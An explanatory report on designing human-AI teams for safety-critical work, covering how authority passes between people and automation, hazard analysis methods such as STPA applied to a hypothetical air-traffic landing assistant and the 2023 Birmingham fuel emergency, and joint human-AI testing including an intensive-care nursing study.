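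A system in US fighter aircraft warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. A pilot who doesn't respond may be unconscious, so waiting longer would gain little. The National Academies committee reports that the system has been credited with saving several lives but may make pilots more complacent.

The Royal Australian Air Force draws a lesson for its own teams from a civil aviation case in which an autonomous landing system safely handled a real emergency after cabin pressurisation failed. A single success can't show how often such a system would take over when it shouldn't.

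Switching control automatically can confuse people, particularly if it happens often. In one experiment that Inagaki cites, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. A team also needs a reliable way to hand authority back. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya in Japan unintentionally commanded the autopilot to abort the landing and climb. He then decided to land anyway, but didn't cancel the command correctly. He pushed the aircraft down and the autopilot pushed it up, each harder in response to the other, and the aircraft crashed.

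### Asking for a change

In the remaining method, a team member requests the change. A controller might tell the assistant to handle all ordinary traffic, or the assistant might ask the controller to decide a case it can't resolve. When people choose the level of automation themselves, they can prepare for the change. According to the National Academies committee, a 2021 review by Calhoun found that letting people choose generally led to lower workload and better performance than letting the system choose, and that people preferred it, though there were few studies.

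Letting people decide when to switch on automation has a weakness, because they need help most when they have the least time to ask for it. Inagaki quotes Rouse, an early researcher in the field, who argued that a person with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. In experiments by Harris and colleagues, letting people switch on the automation themselves was less helpful when workload could change suddenly, and tired participants were less likely to switch it on even when they were supposed to.

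In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett says that most autonomous systems can't recognise their own limits and call for help. The supervisor then has to notice the trouble without being alerted, which the operator in Tempe failed to do. A request also uses some of the time available, so an AI that asks for help ten seconds before a deadline in effect leaves the supervisor too little time to prevent a failure.

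A team can combine the three methods. At the airport, an agreement could limit what the assistant may do in a fuel emergency, the pilot's report could trigger it, and the controller could cancel it with a single command. The level the agreement should specify also depends on what the team most needs. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure in a nuclear power plant at levels 5, 6 and 7. The work took the least time at level 6, where the operator had a limited time to veto, but the operator's workload was lowest at level 7, where the automation acted first and reported afterwards.

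### Firefighting robots and moral decisions

For some decisions, people disagree about the correct answer. If a robot finds two victims in a burning building and can help only one at a time, there may be no agreed way to score its choice, so a designer can't assign values to *a* or *h*. It may still make sense to involve a person, because a person can answer for the decision.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied this kind of division in firefighting. In their approach, the robot estimates how morally sensitive a decision is, passes sensitive ones to the human and makes the others itself. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, first worked with experts on how to measure whether the human in such a team has meaningful control. The resulting method combines objective and subjective indicators of whether an outcome can be traced to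 a responsible person, and requires the reasons behind the outcome. A good outcome alone doesn't prove control, because the human may have approved the robot's proposal without understanding it.

Verhagen then used the method to study different degrees of autonomy and different explanations in morally sensitive situations. The findings suggest that people would rather be more involved than give the AI more autonomy. People also took on more moral responsibility when the AI explained the possible consequences of a decision.

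These results support telling people what is at stake when the AI hands them a decision. They don't show that the people's decisions were safer, because people who want to be involved may still decide badly or too late. The choice between two victims may also be both the most morally sensitive decision of the mission and the most urgent. If a rule always sends that choice to the human, both victims could die while the human is busy elsewhere. The robot would need instructions for what to do if the human doesn't answer, and people would have to make that moral decision before the fire.

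The same dissertation describes a robot for searching buildings that handles less controversial decisions. Firefighters have trouble steering a robot by its camera when visibility is poor. This robot instead proposes its next destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself, so firefighters can follow where it is going and why without having to steer.

### Sorting tasks by risk and complexity

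Afroogh and colleagues propose a simpler way to assign roles. They rate a task's risk and its complexity on three levels each, which gives nine cells, and match the cells to three roles. An autonomous AI does the task with minimal oversight. An assistive AI shares the work. An "adversarial" AI looks for flaws in the human's reasoning and argues for alternatives. The four corners of the grid show the idea:

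| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | The AI acts alone, as in approving routine requests for time off | Human and AI develop ideas together, as in brainstorming |
| High risk | A human closely oversees the AI, as in dispensing medication | A human leads and the AI challenges the decision, as in medical diagnosis |

Besides acting or asking, an AI can usefully take an adversarial role. An AI that criticises a doctor's diagnosis may catch errors while leaving the decision to the doctor, who keeps practising diagnosis.

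The evidence for the grid is weak. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs validation in specific fields. They cite Dai and Singh's estimate that using AI as a second opinion for high-risk patients reduces missed diagnoses by roughly 38% to 68%. But that estimate compares a second opinion with using no AI, so it isn't evidence that the grid assigns roles better than another scheme would.

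The scheme also uses "risk" in two senses. Afroogh and colleagues define it as the consequences of an error, but Dai and Singh's intermediate-risk patients are the ones whose condition is most uncertain, so "risk" there seems to mean the chance that a patient is ill. Dai and Singh found it better not to use AI for some of these patients. Afroogh and colleagues use that result to support their middle row, though it has little bearing on tasks in which an error would do moderate harm. The result also contradicts their claim that nothing justifies leaving AI out completely.

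For an AI teammate in an emergency, the grid's most serious gap is that it doesn't account for time, which Afroogh and colleagues leave for future research. An ambiguous engine alert just before V1 is both high-risk and complex, so under the grid, the pilot would lead and the AI would raise objections, but they would have only two seconds to do this. In Inagaki's model, the computer should decide at that moment. The landing assistant's task would also stay in the same cell whether the pilot reported the fuel shortage forty minutes or forty seconds before the jet had to turn towards the runway.

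## How can designers find dangerous situations before the team is built?

Rules about authority help only in situations that someone has thought of. An airport can write an agreement for fuel emergencies because people in aviation know that aircraft sometimes run short of fuel. Designers also have to find dangerous situations that nobody has listed yet, preferably while the system is still easy to change. This search, which engineers call hazard analysis, comes before any numerical estimate of risk because nobody can estimate the risk of a situation they haven't considered.

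### The fuel emergency at Birmingham

The real emergency that inspired Larwood and colleagues' example gives an idea of what such a search has to find. *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes the emergency.

On 21 December 2023, a Boeing 787 from Cancún with 301 people on board was waiting to land at Manchester in strong winds. The crew asked to divert to East Midlands Airport, their planned alternative. The controller there refused at 07:31, believing the airport could take only aircraft the size of a Boeing 737. Five minutes later, the office that allocates parking stands confirmed that the airport could take a 787. The controller called the crew at 07:40 to tell them but got no answer, and the jet went to Birmingham.

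The crew was about one nautical mile from touchdown there when they got a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and broke off the landing. They declared a fuel emergency to the "Radar" controller, who told them to expect to fly 25 nautical miles before landing. The "Director" controller at the next desk then took over the jet and put another aircraft ahead of it, because that aircraft was already on the frequency when the jet called. The jet flew 53 nautical miles and landed with 1,250 kg of fuel, less than its final reserve of 1,911 kg, which should cover 30 minutes of circling.

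The extra distance used about 400 kg of fuel. Without it the jet would still have landed below its reserve, with around 1,650 kg, so the sequencing decision wasn't the only cause. But 400 kg is enough for about six minutes of flying at the burn rate used to calculate the reserve. According to the investigators' analysis, which AeroInside's *TUI B788 at Birmingham on Dec 21st 2023, landed below minimum fuel* reproduces, losing that fuel would have left the crew fewer options if they had met windshear again.

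No AI took part, and no equipment broke. The Director controller knew about the emergency, but Birmingham's internal investigation concluded that a complex situation and a high workload led the controller to miss the chance to put the jet first. A designer who listed only the parts that could fail would not have found this danger.

### Working down from the loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such dangers. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that it covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". Fault tree analysis, an older method, works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes STPA as similar but broader, because it includes scenarios without any failure.

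*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps. The first is to identify unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The handbook's sample losses, which the Eclipse Foundation reproduces, include death or injury, damage to the vehicle and failure of the mission. For the landing assistant, the worst loss is the death of people on board. Hazards include an aircraft having to fly further than its fuel allows and two aircraft coming too close together.

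The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The assistant recommends a sequence to the controller, the controller instructs the pilots, and the pilots fly the aircraft. Radar positions and radio messages travel in the other direction. The analyst can treat a recommendation as a control action, even though it isn't an order, because the controller may act on it.

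In the third step, the analyst looks for the situations in which each control action would be unsafe. *Unsafe Communication*, an appendix that summarises Leveson's work, defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives the example of a car's computer that shifts the transmission into Park while the car is moving. A driver who is parking wants the same command, so the analyst can't just list "shifting into Park" as unsafe. Each entry has to name the controller, the action, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context.

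There are four ways for an action to be unsafe. The landing assistant can serve as an example of each:

| Type | Unsafe control action | When the same behaviour would be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant recommends no new sequence when a jet in a fuel emergency is behind aircraft that could wait | The jet is already first |
| Wrongly given | The assistant recommends putting another aircraft ahead of the jet when this lengthens the jet's path | The other aircraft will have landed long before the jet arrives |
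| Given too late | The assistant recommends putting the jet first after the jet has passed the point where it could turn straight towards the runway | The jet has plenty of fuel and loses only a few minutes |
| Stopped too soon | The assistant stops keeping the jet first once it has permission to land, and the jet then breaks off its landing | The jet has landed and left the runway |

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, such as keeping an aircraft at the front of the queue. Designers can easily overlook it here because permission to land seems to end the problem, but the jet at Birmingham already had that permission when it met the windshear.

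### From an unsafe action to a requirement

The analyst drafts a safety requirement by reversing the unsafe action. "The assistant recommends prioritizing the jet too late" becomes "The assistant recommends prioritizing the jet in time." Nobody can check this requirement until someone defines "in time."

Suppose the controller has 40 seconds, as in the earlier timing example. Checking a recommendation and giving the instructions takes the controller 26 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If the times are normally distributed, the controller finishes within 26 + 1.28 × 8 ≈ 36 seconds 90% of the time. To meet the deadline that often, the assistant can take no more than about 4 seconds. Designers might then write the requirement as, "Within 3 seconds of a controller recording a fuel emergency, the assistant recommends a sequence in which no other aircraft delays the one in difficulty,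 or displays that it has found none."

The last clause keeps the controller from waiting for an answer that isn't coming. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) add conditions like this separately. They first reverse each hazard to state what must never happen, then write "if-then" rules for how the system should respond if it happens anyway.

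The fourth step of STPA is to work out loss scenarios, the chains of causes that could lead a controller to take the unsafe action. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a model of the thing it controls, and feedback can make that model wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft that crashed because its computer disabled the thrusters while the craft was still above the ground. The landing legs had vibrated as they unfolded, a sensor had registered this as touchdown, and the computer had recorded the craft as landed.

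The landing assistant could also have a false belief. At Birmingham, the crew said "mayday" on the Radar controller's frequency but never on the Director controller's. This made little difference to the Director controller, because the colleague at the next desk had passed the message on. But an assistant that listened only to the Director's frequency would have missed the emergency. The three-second limit wouldn't help, since it starts only when somebody records the emergency in the system. So the designer needs a second requirement, for instance that a controller at any desk can record an emergency and that the assistant at every other desk receives the record within a second.

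The refusal at East Midlands had a similar cause. The air traffic staff were wrong about the airport's capacity because they had asked the airfield operations unit instead of the office that allocates stands. The airport later specified which office must answer such questions, which is similar to how an analyst would change the feedback in the control structure.

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed robot they are developing to hold up patients too weak to keep still for a breast X-ray. A radiographer can't do this by hand because of the radiation. Here too, many of the hazards they found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading what the robot was doing, not from broken parts. Their new requirements make the robot's safety less dependent on people acting at exactly the right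 moment.

### Two controllers and one aircraft

So far the assistant has only given advice. Under the working agreement from the last section, it could also delay other aircraft by up to five minutes without approval during a fuel emergency, so the analyst has to consider what happens when the human and the assistant both act. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, point out that people in teams change who has authority, coordinate and help each other finish tasks. Designers are copying these behaviours in human-machine teams, but the usual ways of modelling a system don't fully capture them.

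Kopeikin (2024) built an extension called STPA-Teaming on this work, in a doctoral thesis at MIT. The analyst first adds nine kinds of team interaction to the control diagram, then looks for combinations of actions that are unsafe together, and finally looks for their causes. The search covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. At the airport, these might be:

- **Gap:** The controller expects the assistant to delay a propeller aircraft. The aircraft needs a delay of six minutes, which the assistant may not order, so nobody delays it.
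- **Overlap:** The controller and the assistant send the same aircraft in different directions.
- **Transfer:** The controller cancels the agreement while one of the assistant's instructions is on its way to a pilot, who doesn't know whether it still applies.
- **Mismatch:** The controller thinks the assistant is only making recommendations, but it is already giving instructions.

In the overlap, each instruction could be safe on its own, so an analyst who checks the controller and the assistant separately may approve both. At Birmingham, which involved a transfer between two people, the Radar controller gave the crew the estimate of 25 nautical miles, but the Director controller then decided the landing order.

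The number of combinations grows quickly. If two team members can each give or withhold ten different commands, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, even ignoring timing. Kopeikin's method keeps the number manageable by using an algorithm that works at a more abstract level.

Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the method's inventor did the analysis. A second look at any system may also find something new, whatever the method. A fairer comparison would have two similar groups of analysts use different methods on the same unfamiliar system.

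### Following two decision loops

Larwood and colleagues start from the exchanges between the human and the machine. Their method builds on work by LaMonica and colleagues, who drew each team member's work as a loop of four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. The controller and the assistant each observe the traffic, make sense of it and choose a place for the extra aircraft, possibly at very different speeds. The controller then uses one of the two plans.

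The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw both loops side by side in one diagram of the activity.
2. Mark every point where an action by one member leads to an action by the other. At one such point, the assistant recommends a landing sequence and the controller observes it.
3. Go through a general list of failure types for each of these exchanges.
4. Rewrite each relevant failure in terms of the particular job.
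5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

The general list has two parts. One asks whether people use the AI's output as its designer intended, or misuse, abuse or ignore it. The other asks about the machine's behaviour. Besides accuracy and robustness, it covers four properties, here with invented examples for the landing assistant:

| Property | Question | Possible failure |
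|---|---|---|
| Bias | Do the errors follow a pattern? | The assistant overestimates the speed of every small propeller aircraft |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | Two controllers looking at the same traffic get different sequences |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input greatly change the output? | One aircraft slows down slightly and the whole order changes |
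| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of doubtful data and report its own doubts? | The assistant presents a near tie as a clear choice |

In their air traffic example, Larwood and colleagues apply the list to the moment when the controller sees the recommended sequence. An unstable output becomes "the recommended sequence is changing frequently". They split an output that people can't understand in time into two failures, one where the recommendation makes no sense to the operator and one where it makes sense but takes too long to work out.

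The difference matters because only the second depends on the time available. A sequence that takes a minute to understand is a minor annoyance on a quiet afternoon but useless if the jet has to turn in 40 seconds. A sequence that makes no sense to the controller is useless either way. A designer could fix the slow sequence for emergencies by showing only the next two aircraft, but would have to redesign the explanation to fix the confusing one.

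Designers can trace the failure backwards to possible causes, which include an unstable sequence as well as the unusual data discussed earlier. If the sequence changes every 15 seconds and the controller needs 26 seconds to check it and give the instructions, the controller will never finish in time. Designers can also trace the failure forwards to its effects on the controller, who gets no benefit from the advice and may eventually ignore it or follow it blindly.

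Larwood and colleagues mention hysteresis as a fix for unstable outputs, which means that a system changes its output only when the input has moved by more than a set margin. For example, the assistant might keep its current sequence unless a new one saved at least two minutes, which would keep the controller's display steady in ordinary traffic. In a fuel emergency, though, the same rule could stop the assistant from showing a sequence that would save the jet one minute of fuel, which would be a new unsafe control action of the "not given" type. Designers therefore have to repeat the analysis with any fix included.

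They also suggest designing the assistant for somewhat more extreme conditions than the airport expects, teaching operators when to trust it, and watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept. A controller who accepts every sequence within a second, for example, is probably not checking any of them.

The air traffic example is only an illustration. Larwood and colleagues report no trial with controllers and no comparison with other methods, so we don't know how many real problems the method finds. The method also covers only exchanges between a human and a machine. The handover at Birmingham was between two people, so an analyst using the method would have missed it unless they had drawn both controllers and examined the link between them. Larwood and colleagues intend the method to be used alongside ordinary human factors analysis, which could cover that handover.

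### A method for beginners and a catalogue of risks

Both STPA and the paired loops require a lot of specialist work. SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) describes a simpler method for aviation companies that have little experience of how people work with automation. The method aims to "achieve 80% of the results for 20% of the cost", but these figures are a goal rather than a measurement. The user breaks the existing job down into tasks and subtasks, proposes how to divide them between the human and the machine, and then looks for risks in that division.

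The method starts from a job that people already do, so it is good at showing what the job would lose, such as the picture of the traffic that a controller builds by working out the landing sequence by hand. The consortium warns that the method needs changes before use on an entirely new system. The method deals mainly with people, so technical faults and organisational problems need separate analysis.

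*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) sorts problems from healthcare, journalism, defence and other fields into six groups, including misplaced trust, mental overload, unclear accountability and loss of skill. It also describes how one problem can cause another over four stages, from dividing up the work to using the AI for years. For example, if roles are unclear at the start, people may slip into passive monitoring, lose track of the situation and then miss an error.

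An analyst can use the model as a reminder of slow changes that a diagram of a single emergency leaves out. The model also explains why a remedy can backfire, as when a long explanation overloads the person it was meant to help. But the categories are too general to produce a requirement by themselves. For example, a designer can't tell from "mental overload" which message to remove from the screen, or when. Ahmed and colleagues present the links between the groups as a concept that researchers still have to test.

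The methods start in different places, so they tend to find different things:

| Method | Starting point | A danger it should reveal at the airport | A danger it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Losses and the actions that could cause them | The assistant puts another aircraft ahead of the jet | A condition missing from the control diagram |
| STPA-Teaming | Combinations of actions | The controller and the assistant give conflicting instructions | A team member missing from the diagram |
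| Paired loops | Exchanges between human and machine | The controller can't understand the advice in time | A poor handover between two controllers |
| SafeTeam | The tasks in an existing job | The controller no longer builds up a picture of the traffic | A fault in the software |
| Ahmed and colleagues' taxonomy | Problems seen in other fields | Controllers lose their skills over several years | One wrong recommendation at a critical moment |

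Some evidence supports combining methods. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imagined AI company that uses AI agents to write its own code. One method revealed safety duties with no named owner, another showed how delays could make a valid intervention useless, and the third showed how safeguards could weaken gradually through everyday work. Adriaensen (2022) tested three methods on one case of a robot working beside people and judged that each added something to traditional risk analysis. Both studies show that the methods can produce different findings, but not that the combined findings are complete.

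### The situations nobody imagines

All of these methods depend on the analyst to supply the contexts. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* makes this step more systematic for a command that opens a train's doors. The analyst lists the conditions that matter: whether the train is moving, whether it is at the platform, whether there is an emergency, whether something blocks the door, and whether the door is already open. The analyst then judges the command in each combination of these conditions.

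The five conditions have two possible values each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Listing them all in a table guards against overlooking a case such as an emergency between stations. But if it also matters which side of the train the platform is on, the table needs 64 rows, and nothing in the 32-row version shows that half the cases are missing.

Leveson claims that STPA can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development. It can certainly reveal unexpected combinations of things the analysts already know. For example, an analyst who knew that controllers hand aircraft to one another, and that pilots don't always repeat a mayday call, could have predicted that an assistant might miss the emergency. An analyst who didn't know that pilots sometimes fail to repeat the call would have had no reason to look for this danger.

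The results therefore depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts working from the same sources to draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make the analysts' judgements open to inspection. The mammography team combined STPA with SHARD, a method in which analysts ask what would happen if each function were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that even with these prompts, the result depends on how creatively the analysts think.

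Users complained that the search for loss scenarios felt improvised compared with the earlier steps. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) set out to give the search a formal structure, so that the results would depend less on the analyst and reviewers could find gaps. After testing, Thomas reported in 2025 that the new version was more repeatable and often caught flaws that nobody had known about, but took longer to teach. A structured list is also easier to check for gaps than a loose collection of stories, but a reviewer with the same blind spots as the analyst will still miss the same gaps.

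Limited evidence suggests that STPA finds problems other methods miss. Kim summarises two cases in *STPA to Subsea*. Japan's space agency tried the method on an uncrewed spacecraft and found everything a fault tree analysis had found, plus design flaws, software errors and dangerous interactions. The other case was a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analysis. Two people then spent three months applying STPA to it and found so many flaws that deployment slipped by six months.

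These cases are good evidence that STPA can find serious problems that older methods miss. They can't show what fraction of all existing problems STPA finds, because nobody has a complete list.

Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many hazards they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If its 24 hazards are also 60% of all hazards, the total is 40. Together the teams found 36 different hazards, so they missed about 4.

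The estimate assumes, probably wrongly, that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams' chances of finding it are independent. If there were 20 more hazards that neither team would think of because of their shared training, the estimate would still be 40. The airport would do better to recruit the second team from controllers, pilots and maintenance staff than from more safety engineers. A large disagreement between the teams is useful evidence that many hazards are missing, but teams that think alike may agree closely and still miss many.

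There is even less evidence for new kinds of human-machine teams. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) discuss electric aircraft that take off vertically and divide work between people and machines in unfamiliar ways. They argue that showing these teams to be safe will require a body of relevant, reproducible research.

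Even a good analysis describes the system as planned. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that SHARD's findings lose much of their value if the finished system departs from the design analyzed. An AI teammate can depart from that design without anyone redrawing the diagram, for instance when the supplier retrains the model and the assistant begins to change its recommendations more often. The designers then have to revisit the list of unsafe actions and run trials with real users to learn whether the controllers can still keep up.

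## How is a human-AI team tested under the conditions that matter?

A supplier can test the landing assistant by running it on thousands of recorded traffic situations and counting the unsafe sequences it recommends. This measures the AI's error rate, p in the harm formula, but not controllability, because no controller takes part.

### Why separate tests are not enough

An airport can't work out how well a controller and an AI will perform together by testing each separately and combining the results. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews that shows why. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. If their errors were independent and people always knew whose answer to believe, the pair would have been right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.27 × 0.45). Instead, people using the AI would have done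 better to accept all its answers.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) proposes that safety tests should check whether the human and the AI make different mistakes, because then each can make up for the other's. In the hotel example, the 88% is what the team could achieve if their mistakes differed. But people get that benefit only if they can tell when the AI is wrong, and testers can't find out whether they can by comparing a list of the human's errors with a list of the AI's.

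Testing only the AI can make the worse team look better. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which some updates made an AI more accurate but reduced the team's performance. Users had learned when to expect the AI's errors, and the updates made that knowledge out of date. This is another reason to measure controllability again after an update.

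The person in the test also needs a realistic way to act. In *Safety in Context* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, the engineer Missy Cummings describes a case in which people could oversee autonomous vehicles but couldn't intervene to prevent a crash. A test that measured only whether those people noticed the danger would have overestimated controllability.

Even a realistic test of the whole team can miss rare situations. In the earlier example, about 1 occasion in 100 is a fuel emergency, so 300 randomly chosen occasions would include about three. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, there is only a 6% chance that the controllers would see even one unsafe recommendation in an emergency.

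### Joint Activity Testing

Testers can instead choose difficult situations deliberately. The Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab at Ohio State University has been developing a method for this since 2020. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method measures how well people and machines perform together as situations get harder. Testers also give people strong, mediocre and poor advice from the AI, then plot the team's performance against the difficulty.

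The hazard analysis can supply difficult cases for the airport. The National Academies committee also recommends observing people at work and interviewing them to find out which situations arise. The table below gives invented results for the landing assistant. Each figure is the percentage of trials in which the controller issues a safe sequence in time.

| | No assistant | Good advice | Mediocre advice | Misleading advice |
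|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet traffic | 99% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Evening rush | 95% | 99% | 94% | 80% |
| Fuel emergency | 85% | 96% | 82% | 45% |

Suppose that 90% of occasions are quiet, 9% are rush hours and 1% are emergencies, and that in all three the advice is good 95% of the time, mediocre 3% and misleading 2%. The assistant then raises the overall success rate from 98.5% to 99.7%. But a controller who gets misleading advice in an emergency succeeds only 45% of the time, compared with 85% without the assistant, so misleading advice in emergencies needs a separate safeguard. The table also shows that even mediocre advice is slightly worse than none when traffic is heavy.

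Morey and Rayo designed the method to help testers anticipate situations they haven't tested. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page promoting the method for commercial use, says it can identify "brittleness" (a collapse in performance) in rare but critical scenarios. This is only possible if the tests come close enough to the collapse. In the earlier timing example, an undisturbed controller needs 30 seconds on average to correct an error, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. It would succeed almost 100% of the time with a 60-second budget and 99% with 50 seconds. Extending that trend to 30 seconds would suggest a success rate of about 98%, but the true figure is 50%. Testers therefore need to keep making the task harder until the team starts to fail.

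### Nurses with misleading predictions

The lab usually works with 20 to 30 participants, but one of its tests involved 462. Morey, Rayo and their colleague David Woods published the results in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 of the participants were nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 were licensed nurses.

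Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's percentage prediction that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

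AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. The article gives no separate figure for mediocre predictions, which a hospital would need to see how inaccurate the predictions can become before nurses are better off without them.

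These percentages compare the change in participants' concern with the gap between their average ratings for emergencies and for other patients when they worked without AI. Suppose those averages were 7 and 4, a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowered their concern about an emergency patient by 3.3 points, that would count as 110% worse. The rating would fall from 7 to 3.7, so participants would be less concerned about that patient than about a typical patient who was not in danger.

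An average would hide this result. If 95% of predictions are of the best kind and 5% are of the worst, and each kind has the effect at the middle of its range (a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%), the average is still a gain of about 52%.

The study also shows that people can miss an AI's errors even when they wouldn't make those errors alone. The AI struggled with some cases that participants found easy without it. When a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Follow-up analyses suggested that they couldn't reliably tell when the AI was right. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have suggested that the nurses could catch its mistakes.

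Adding the annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Designers who hope explanations will help people catch errors should therefore test the explanations with wrong predictions, since an explanation can look useful when the AI is right.

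The study used only ten cases, so the figures for the best and worst predictions must depend on a few patients, however many participants are recruited. The participants rated their concern but didn't treat anyone, so the study measured their judgement and not whether help would have arrived in time. Twelve licensed nurses are also too few to show how experienced staff would respond. The finding that wrong advice can spoil good judgement fits the pathology experiment, but the size of the effect may be quite different on a real ward.

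Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the researchers derive from this work. Organisations should evaluate people and AI together, and across the full range from strong to weak AI performance. The researchers also warn against simply patching each failure found in testing, because no test finds every failure and a patch can introduce new ones. They want organisations to use the results to help people recognise and recover from errors that nobody predicted.

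### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose a team gets through n emergencies without a failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the team may have been lucky. If each emergency has the same probability p of a failure and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

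The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation works well when n is above 30 or so. Turned around, it shows how many trials without a failure the airport would need to support the figures from the landing example:

| What the airport wants to show | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| The assistant is wrong in at most 2% of emergencies | 150 |
| The assistant is wrong in at most 0.5% of emergencies | 600 |
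| An error goes uncorrected in at most 0.2% of emergencies | 1,500 |
| The controller misses at most 10% of the assistant's errors | 30, each with an error to catch |

If the airport has 10 fuel emergencies in each period, as in the earlier example, it would take 60 periods to observe 600 of them. The test needs at least 600, and about 950 if it allows one error. Even a good assistant that is wrong 0.25% of the time, half the limit, would probably fail, because it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 600 emergencies without an error.

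The last row of the table suggests a shortcut. The supplier could run the assistant alone through 150 simulated emergencies, which a computer can do quickly, and the airport could plant 30 errors to see whether the controllers catch them all. If both tests succeed, multiplying the two limits on the failure rates gives 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. Testing the whole team would take 1,500 trials to reach the same limit, although the combined confidence from the separate tests is somewhat lower because either limit could be wrong.

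Planting an error in every trial reduces the number of trials needed, but the method depends on the planted errors being as hard to catch as the assistant's real ones. Controllers who meet an error in every trial will also soon start watching for the next one, which probably makes them seem more vigilant than they would be at work. The airport could avoid this by making errors as rare in the test as they are in use, but at an error rate of 2%, it would take 1,500 emergencies to produce 30 errors.

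The trials may also not be independent. Suppose the supplier produced the 600 emergencies by repeating 30 scenarios 20 times each. If the assistant always gives the same answer for the same traffic, the supplier has tested it on only 30 situations, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.5%. Similarly, 600 trials with the same five controllers provide little information about how much controllers differ.

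To estimate how often the team will fail in service, the trials also have to be a fair sample of the emergencies that will occur. Cases from a hazard analysis are good for finding failures, but analysts pick them for being dangerous, so the share that the team fails is not an estimate of its failure rate in service. An airport that needs both to find failures and to estimate their rate has to run two sets of trials.

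### What a simulation assumes

Few organisations can wait for hundreds of real emergencies to test a team, and testers can't plant errors in real ones. A simulator can produce a fuel emergency whenever the tester wants one and repeat it with other controllers or another version of the assistant, without putting lives at risk if the team fails.

The simulated situations have to resemble those the team will face. Cummings gives the example of Cruise, which expanded to San Francisco without training its self-driving cars enough on articulated buses. A simulator with only rigid buses could not have revealed this problem, however many miles the cars drove in it.

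The people in the simulator also have to behave as they do at work, but being observed can prevent this. At the same workshop, the psychologist Tara Behrend described an AI-based surgical training system that recorded students' mistakes. The students were so afraid of making one that they performed unnaturally. Controllers in a simulator may also be more alert than usual, like the participants in the laboratory experiments, but testers can reduce this by hiding a single emergency in a long routine shift. Testing thirty planted errors this way would take thirty four-hour sessions, or 120 hours, preferably with a different controller in each.

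Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose testing in three tiers: the AI alone for basic screening, then the AI with a substitute for the human, and finally the AI with real participants. The substitute could be another AI model trained on records of human behaviour. They would reserve the last tier mainly for systems close to deployment, because testing with real participants is slow and expensive.

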